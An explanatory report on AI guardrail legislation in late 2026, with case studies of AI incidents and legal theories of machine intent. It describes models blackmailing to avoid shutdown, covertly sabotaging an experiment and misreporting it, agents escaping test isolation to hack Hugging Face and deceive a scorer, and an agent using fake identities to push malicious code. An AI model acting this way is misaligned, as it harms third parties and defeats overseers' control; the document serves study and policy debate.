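# Should governments require guardrails against AI deliberately harming people, and what would they cover?

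## What the question asks and where the law stands

AI safety law obliges the companies that build or run artificial intelligence to prevent certain kinds of damage. For years the debate over it dealt mainly with people who misuse software and with software that fails. In 2026 legislatures also took up cases in which an AI system, working on a task or a test, takes a harmful step that nobody told it to take. In July a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of the constraints its developer had set. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described what the model did as a possible string of white-collar felonies, had a human done it. Whether governments should require developers to guard against such conduct, and what the requirement would have to cover, depends partly on a few terms that engineers and lawmakers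 use slightly differently.

### Models, agents and the companies behind them

A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which the developer runs it over an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until the output is useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters measure computing or money instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would put frontier developers under federal oversight, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so only companies with many thousands of chips reach the threshold. The bill puts heavier duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million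 and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years; for a "very large" one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill about shutting systems down, has a different test for coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and that it covers operators who offer such a system to others only if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A young laboratory with a powerful model and few customers could therefore fall under the FRONTIER Act but not the Kill Switch Act.

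A model alone only produces output. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run code, send messages or buy things. The model receives a goal and writes a command, the surrounding software executes the command, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next one. This loop can run for hours without anyone watching. When a chatbot proposes something harmful, a person still has to carry it out, but an agent can carry it out itself.

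If an accounting firm rents access to a model and builds an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, the laboratory that trained the model is the developer and the accounting firm is the deployer. The FRONTIER Act uses "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a model available to a third party, which is something the developer does. A company can be both developer and deployer when it runs its own model in-house, as OpenAI did in July. Its agent's breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

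Rules that apply only to products on the market do not cover this stage. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but their bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have covered the breach. The FRONTIER Act does cover a developer's internal use of its models.

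### What a guardrail is

A guardrail is any measure that stops a harmful action by an AI system or makes it less likely. The invoice agent can illustrate the main types.

- Training: over many practice cases, the developer rewards the model for stopping to ask when the only way to finish a job is to use somebody else's password.
- Monitoring: a second program reads each command before it runs, and holds any payment to an unfamiliar account until a person has checked it.
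- Containment: while the accountants are trying the agent out, they keep it on a computer with no internet connection and a copy of the ledger, where a deleted file costs nothing.
- Access limits: the agent's login allows it to prepare payments but not to send them.
- Shutdown: a manager has a control that halts the agent and cancels its passwords at once.

Some guardrails are already ordinary legal advice. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, suggests that businesses restrict what their AI systems may do and set up a way to suspend or disable autonomous functions.

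Training shapes what an AI system attempts, while monitoring, containment, access limits and shutdown mostly restrict what an attempt can achieve. A legislature that wants to "prevent AI from harming people" has to decide which of these it means, and some are easier to inspect than others. It is much easier for an official to establish that a test computer has no internet connection than that a model would never try to find one.

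### Four ways in which people come to harm

Harm through AI can come about by misuse, by accident, by the system's own choice or by order.

In misuse, a person wants the harm and uses the system to cause it, as when a thief has a model write software that breaks into bank accounts. In an accident, the system fails, as when an invoice agent misreads a decimal point and pays a supplier ten times the amount owed. In self-chosen harm, the system selects a harmful step because it serves the system's goal, though nobody wanted the harm and nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense. Suppose a company tells its invoice agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday, and the agent finds that one payment lacks a manager's approval. It then takes the manager's password from an old email and approves the payment itself. "Chosen" here describes how the system arrived at its action; whether it had anything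 like a mind or an intention is a separate dispute. Finally, a person with authority may order the harm, as when a military commander directs an AI system against a target.

A requirement aimed at AI *deliberately* harming people is mainly about self-chosen harm, but governments cannot draft or enforce it without including the other three kinds.

Accidents are relevant because they can look identical to deliberate harm from the outside. In both cases the supplier has money it should not have, and investigators can tell whether the agent made a mistake or bypassed a control only from a record of its commands, and perhaps of the reasoning it wrote down. That record may be getting less informative. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory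 audits, said it is becoming harder to understand why the newest models act as they do.

Misuse is relevant because it is often unclear how much of an AI's harmful behavior follows from its instructions. In July, an OpenAI test prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, that is, to hack. The testers wanted hacking within the exercise, but the agent continued beyond it. A law that treats misuse differently from harm an AI causes on its own needs a way to determine how much of the result to attribute to the instruction and how much to the agent.

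A rule that no AI system may injure anyone would cover harm that AI is ordered to do, so it would forbid AI weapons that governments deliberately buy. Drafters must either accept that ban or write an exemption and specify who qualifies for it.

The FRONTIER Act makes the same divisions. It defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition has separate branches for help with weapons, grave conduct without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of control, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It has no branch for accidents, so even a deadly malfunction seems to fall outside it unless the malfunction also fits one of the listed kinds of conduct.

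### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. The federal government relies on executive orders and voluntary arrangements, including an accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September. Trump's June order on AI security directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order states that this does not authorise mandatory licensing. Binding rules come from the European Union and US states.

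| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
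| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Adds a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Bars building or deploying AI with the aim of inciting self-harm, violence or crime |
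| US, federal | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed July 2026 | Safety frameworks, audits, licensed outside verifiers, emergency orders |
| US, federal | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed July 2026 | Companies must be able to shut systems down; government may order it |
| US, federal | American AI Security Act | Proposed November 2026 | Government review of powerful models before release |
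| US, federal | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed 2025 | Mandatory government testing before release |
| US, federal | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed September 2026 | Bars release of superintelligence; pauses advanced development until a new agency exists |

The California, New York and Illinois laws all rely on the developer's own written safety plan. The Texas act applies well beyond frontier developers and depends on what a person intended, so it isn't well suited to cases where an agent arrives at a harmful act unprompted. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam.

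The federal bills would put different parts of the government in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give the work to the Department of Commerce, and the Kill Switch Act would give it to Homeland Security. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Risk Evaluation Act, which would place the testing in the Department of Energy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists an AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents.

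### Congress after the November elections

All the federal bills in the table lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump can still veto bills, and he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, according to a November wire story on WFTV's site. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting, Democrats would need around 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

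Some Republicans are interested. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the handover, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a Senate draft on that subject by Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline of another bill on 19 November. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model.

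In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Members have not decided whether a new committee should handle AI, and several incoming chairs would lose jurisdiction if one did.

The sharper division is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has since proposed a federal floor, which would displace weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and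 the new text is still unpublished. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a Washington panel on 1 December at which the head of a technology trade group asked for one harmonised standard for companies in all 50 states. A Republican legislator from Utah objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, saying that three years is a very long time in AI.

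The dispute behind the bills is whether to require anything at all. Supporters of a requirement argue that companies cannot police themselves, especially as their systems do more on their own and reveal less of their reasoning. Senator Elizabeth Warren and the campaigners for mandatory audits make similar arguments. Trump objects to anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market, and he encourages "self-policing". Industry groups warn that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms. Opponents can also point out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Baker Botts' law firm commentary *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A third camp thinks guardrails do not go far enough. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence,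 meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and a new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to stop.

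## What AI systems have done that looks like deliberate harm

Most of the evidence that AI systems take harmful steps unprompted comes from tests. Researchers have written fictional scenarios to see whether a model will hurt someone to achieve a goal. Since July 2026, three developers and a British government institute have also disclosed that agents attacked real computer systems during tests. In the British case, the agents also attacked real people. Reports from ordinary use are much rarer.

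Investigators of these cases rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text a model writes before each action, which often includes a reason for the action. But this text does not always include what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic had to revise its first account of its own incidents because it had trusted the chain of thought too readily.

### The blackmail experiment

In *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment published in June 2025, Anthropic put a model in control of email at a fictional company, gave it a goal, and let it learn that the company was about to shut it down or replace it. In the best-known scenario, the model also had evidence that an executive was having an affair. In a message partly quoted by VentureBeat, one model threatened to send proof of the affair to the board and told the executive, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

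| Model | Developer | Runs ending in blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) |

The first six figures come from VentureBeat and NDTV. The last three come from a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. These low rates are not directly comparable with the others because the researchers had adapted the test for those models. Nolan reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) that some models also lied, evaded safeguards or tried to steal corporate secrets.

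A more artificial scenario gave models the chance to let an executive die. Some were willing to, according to FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*.

FOX 29 quotes the researchers as saying that the models turned to harm in tests that closed off the ethical options, and NDTV notes that the models had only two choices. A real employee facing dismissal would have other options. The 96% therefore measures how often Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail under these constraints, and it is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail anybody. The experiment did establish that models from several companies would choose a plainly harmful act, without being told to, when it served their goal.

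### Newer models in simulated workplaces

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never blackmail anyone in the same test, and it credits changes to its safety training. The scenario was famous by then, so a good score on it may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, set in a fictional research project at an AI company, the agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal machinery for introspection, and the project leader has overruled it. In the run they describe in most detail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment, then posted a summary that made it look successful. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

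The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 runs and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so, though many of them stopped or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 openly intervened this way in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these numbers because they had refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 runs that it might be in a test.

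Another of their scenarios shows why "harm" and "disobedience" need separate treatment. A fictional founder is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that his investors do not know about. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him hide the payment but refused to rewrite the board minutes to show approval. In another, it reported him to the lawyer handling the closure. He told it to stop, but it later warned the investors. A law against AI systems defying their users would prohibit GPT-5.5's actions in the second run and might allow most of those in the first, while a law against harming people would do roughly the reverse.

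### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the July breach, an agent attacks a program and retrieves hidden data, the "flag", to prove it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks seem to have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models.

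Agents that were stuck on such tasks found a way to use a piece of shared internal infrastructure to leave one another messages and reach the internet. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

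Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read a published paper about ExploitGym, and the agents inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating. They began working together to deceive or tamper with the scorer. They targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scoring worked. METR concludes that learning about the scoring was the main reason for the attack, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. On either account the agents were trying to cheat on a test. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had obtained the flags.

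No investigator found that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, and joined in because it would help the other agents. OpenAI published a passage in which one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. It paused until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. "Accident" is a poor description of this conduct, though whether it counts as deliberate depends on what that word can mean for a machine.

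The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical findings, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets and one database among what they reached, and adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. The agents also targeted accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

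The agents used deception throughout the episode, but mostly against a machine. They developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and METR found signs of its use in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials. All the reasoning METR read about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer. In his summary of the same inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst cases he found was a harmful code contribution with a misleading description.

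People at OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the attack with its own evaluation. OpenAI also reviewed how it had trained the model mainly responsible and found that, during one training run, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack.

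METR's account is independent but limited. OpenAI chose the period it covers and agreed to the seven questions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says no removal affected its main conclusions. The investigators spent six days on site and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model, and they did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is probably what legislators would most like to know.

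### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that a review of 141,006 test runs had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in files the first search had missed. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, later turned up nothing else as serious.

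All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access and had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The models did have internet access, because Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional company in its exercise. In four runs, it took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. Its chain of thought shows that it had identified the company as real but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

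Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it encountered showed the year as 2026, and it never revised that conclusion.

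An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view two months later, after rerunning the Mythos 5 case from various points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic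 now attributes the breaches to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model carried on in most replays.

Newer models do better on a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, but still not well. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the 30% could overstate how often they would harm a real target. But Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real targets.

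Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Anthropic was judging its own product, and has so far studied only three of the cases closely. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

### Fake identities in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found an agent that targeted people, whereas the models in the Anthropic breaches attacked machines. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise in which the institute ran seven models through a hacking challenge a total of 122 times. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, across 10 of the runs.

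Seventeen of the 19 came from Mythos 5, mostly from one long series of actions by a single agent. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By that count, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, went out of bounds.

The worst case began when the agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. Maintainers, often volunteers, review each proposed change to such projects. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment.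 The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to test the models' full capabilities, so no agent broke out of a restricted environment. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute concludes that the deception arose as a by-product of pursuing the task.

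According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Still, confusion alone doesn't easily explain why it edited the record after a challenge. If it thought it was in an exercise, it might have done so to fool a fictional reviewer, but it would still have been choosing to deceive.

These incidents often involved agents that were stuck on their tasks. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face attack, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Two of Anthropic's models went looking on the open internet after they had trouble reaching their fictional targets. In several of the British runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. An impossible task with no way to give up puts an agent in a position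 like the one in the blackmail experiment, except that here the testers created it by mistake. Better-designed tests would presumably have prevented some of this conduct, but they would not have prevented all of it, because some of the British agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Injuries and ordinary use

In none of these accounts did an AI system's own choice cause a death or physical injury. Models left people to die only in a fictional scenario. (Deaths after long conversations with chatbots raise a separate question about what counts as harm.) The real victims suffered break-ins, stolen credentials, copied or deleted data and attempted manipulation, and had to spend time working out what had happened. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

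The clearest case outside testing involved an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a library programmers use to draw charts. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues, who cite the case as a real-world warning sign, say the agent did this to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent was running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions for personal use, rather than in a laboratory scenario or a hacking exercise with the filters off. This was the mildest of the real incidents, with no break-in or stolen data.

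The developers argue that the worst conduct is unlikely to spread to ordinary use. Anthropic points out that its models misbehaved when they had been told to carry out a cyberattack and were running without the filters it puts on released products. In its tests, one set of those filters would have blocked all three main cases, and another would have blocked two. The British institute also sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

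It isn't possible to say how common this conduct is, because nobody has published a count of such incidents relative to the total hours that agents work. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts drew largely on tests and training, so it could not show much about what customers' agents do. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

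## What "deliberately" can mean for a machine

When one person kills another, the seriousness of the crime depends largely on the killer's mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Killing on purpose is murder, while killing through recklessness is usually manslaughter. A law against AI systems deliberately harming people has to borrow the categories that courts use for human minds or replace them, and it isn't obvious that the categories fit an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face.

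### Four mental states

The standard ranking of culpability in American criminal law comes from the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have adapted. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) compares it with English law and tries to turn both into definitions that could be applied to software.

- Purpose: the result is the person's "conscious object".
- Knowledge: the person does not aim at the result but is aware that it is "practically certain".
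- Recklessness: the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of the risk but ought to be aware of it.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what the defendant actually had in mind. Negligence requires only that a reasonable person would have seen the danger. Many crimes require at least recklessness, and civil courts handle most cases of negligent harm.

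A person can aim at a result of an act, use it as a means, or merely foresee it as a side effect. A patient who has a rotten tooth pulled aims to end her toothache. Losing the tooth is the means, and the pain of losing it is a side effect that she foresees but does not want. Courts treat means like aims. In an English case of 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, however good his reasons.

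Harm is harder to classify when it is a side effect. In a standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He would be just as happy if the passengers survived, but he knows they will die if the bomb goes off. The Model Penal Code would class his state of mind as knowledge. English lawyers call it oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder.

A person can intend a result even if it is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill his target.

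### A warehouse agent in three versions

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a warehouse and gives it the goal of keeping deliveries on time. Three things might happen.

- (a) The blocked alert: a rack falls on a worker, and a sensor sends out a call for rescue. Rescuers would have to stop the conveyor line, so the agent blocks the alert.
- (b) The faster line: the agent speeds up the line to clear a backlog, although its own forecast shows that more workers will get hurt.
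- (c) The unseen worker: the agent sends a driverless forklift down an aisle. Nothing in its data or its planning represents people in that aisle, and the forklift hits a cleaner.

If a human manager blocked the alert, a court would say that he kept the rescuers away on purpose, because that was how he kept the line running. If the worker then died, the death would strictly be a side effect, because it would not help the manager make his deliveries on time. He would have caused it knowingly if he was practically certain it would happen, and recklessly if he saw only a serious risk. Most people would still say that he deliberately left the worker to die, because they use "deliberately" more loosely here than the law does.

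With the faster line, the injuries are plainly side effects, and the mental state depends on how likely they are. For software, it also depends on whether one counts a single shift or every shift the software runs. If the higher speed adds a one in 1,000 chance of an injury per shift, somebody might defend that risk for a single shift. But if the company runs the same agent in 40 warehouses, three shifts a day, the chance of at least one extra injury within six weeks is above 99%. An agent that takes a small risk each time it sets the speed is therefore following a policy that is practically certain to hurt someone. A government that builds a motorway also knows that people will die on it, so near-certainty across a whole policy can't by itself make an injury deliberate. A court would also have to ask whether the risk was justified.

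In the case of the unseen worker, the agent does not cause harm purposely, knowingly or recklessly. That leaves negligence, and it is more natural to ask what the company should have foreseen than what the agent should have. The company might reply that nobody could have predicted how this particular accident would happen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and AI agents, argues that accepting this defence misplaces responsibility. That seems right for the forklift, because anyone can foresee that a forklift may hit a person, even without predicting the exact circumstances.

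A law limited to deliberate harm would not cover the cleaner's injury. It would also reward companies for building agents that don't predict injuries, since an agent that doesn't predict an injury can't knowingly cause it. When people do something similar, courts call it wilful blindness and can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it.

### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

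Ashton's definitions use no brain and no particular software design. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It had some other action available.
2. It is able to observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
4. The result is its aim. Either the agent explicitly wants the result, or it passed over an action that it estimated was less likely to cause it.

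An agent also directly intends the means to its ends, meaning any result of its action that has to happen for it to get something else it intends. It obliquely intends a side effect if it considers that effect almost certain, given the action or the success of the plan.

The clause about success covers cases like an unreliable bomb. If the bomb on the plane has a one in ten chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But they will almost certainly die if the insurance plot works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. The same can be true of the blocked alert. The agent may expect another worker to hear shouting and fetch help anyway. But if the success of its plan would almost certainly mean the endangered worker's death, the agent obliquely intends that death. It directly intends the absence of rescuers, as a means.

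The second half of condition 4 is the weak point. Taken literally, it makes almost every avoidable side effect directly intended. A slower line would have hurt fewer people, so the agent would directly intend the injuries on the faster one. The same reasoning would apply to the airline passengers, whose deaths Ashton classes as obliquely intended. Ashton defends the clause by saying it reflects how courts infer aims from conduct. For example, someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny aiming to hurt them. That is a good rule of evidence, but as a definition it erases the distinction the other definitions draw between aims and side effects. Ashton also accepts that a self-driving car that only minimised bad outcomes might never drive at all.

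### The counterfactual test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start instead from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

To apply the test, an analyst needs a list of the agent's options, a model of what the agent thinks causes what, and a number for how much it values each way things could turn out, its utility. The account assumes that the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The analyst then takes an alternative action and works out its value while holding the outcome in question at whatever it would have been under the action the agent really took. In symbols, with *a* for the action taken, *a′* for the alternative and *O* for the outcome, the agent intended to affect *O* if

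U(*a*) ≤ U(*a′*, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*).

If the inequality holds, then once *O* is settled the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*.

In the blocked-alert example, suppose the agent values on-time deliveries at 10 and late ones at 0. Blocking the alert subtracts 1 because the agent has to falsify a sensor log. The agent gives no positive or negative value to what happens to the worker.

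| What happens | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| It blocks the alert, nobody comes, and deliveries are on time | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| It passes the alert on, rescuers come, and deliveries are late | 0 |
| It passes the alert on, but rescuers stay away anyway | 10 |
| It passes the alert on and rescuers come, but the worker dies anyway | 0 |

Since 9 is more than 0, the agent blocks the alert. In the third row, rescuers stay away whatever the agent does, and passing the alert on is worth 10. The agent would then pass it on and avoid the trouble of the log, so it intended to keep rescuers away. In the fourth row, the worker dies whatever the agent does, and passing the alert on is still worth 0. The agent would still block the alert, so it did not intend the death.

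These verdicts don't change if the agent cares a little about the worker. Suppose it counts a death as −5. Blocking the alert is then worth 4, which is still more than 0, and the comparisons come out the same way. The agent passes the alert on only if it counts a death as worse than −9. The test therefore identifies what an agent was trying to bring about but doesn't measure how little it valued the victim, which is probably what a jury would hold against a human manager.

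The full definition refines the simple test in two ways. First, it covers agents that may have several goals, any one of which would be reason enough to act. A bomber who wants two people dead would plant the bomb even if one of them were going to die anyway, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave the agent no reason to act if all of them were going to happen anyway, and count everything in that set as intended. Second, they let the analyst choose which alternatives to compare with the action, usually doing nothing or doing what people would normally expect.

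The verdict can depend on how the analyst models the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a trolley will kill five people unless it is diverted onto a side track, where it will hit one man whose body will stop it. If the model has separate entries for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, a person who diverts the trolley intends the impact but not the death. If a single entry covers both, the person intends the death. The warehouse verdict also changes if the model has a single entry for "the worker gets no help and dies". Holding that entry fixed keeps the line running, so passing the alert on is worth 10 and the agent intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single entry suits someone who cannot imagine one event without the other, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about the right model. Two expert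 witnesses at a trial could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the agent intended the death.

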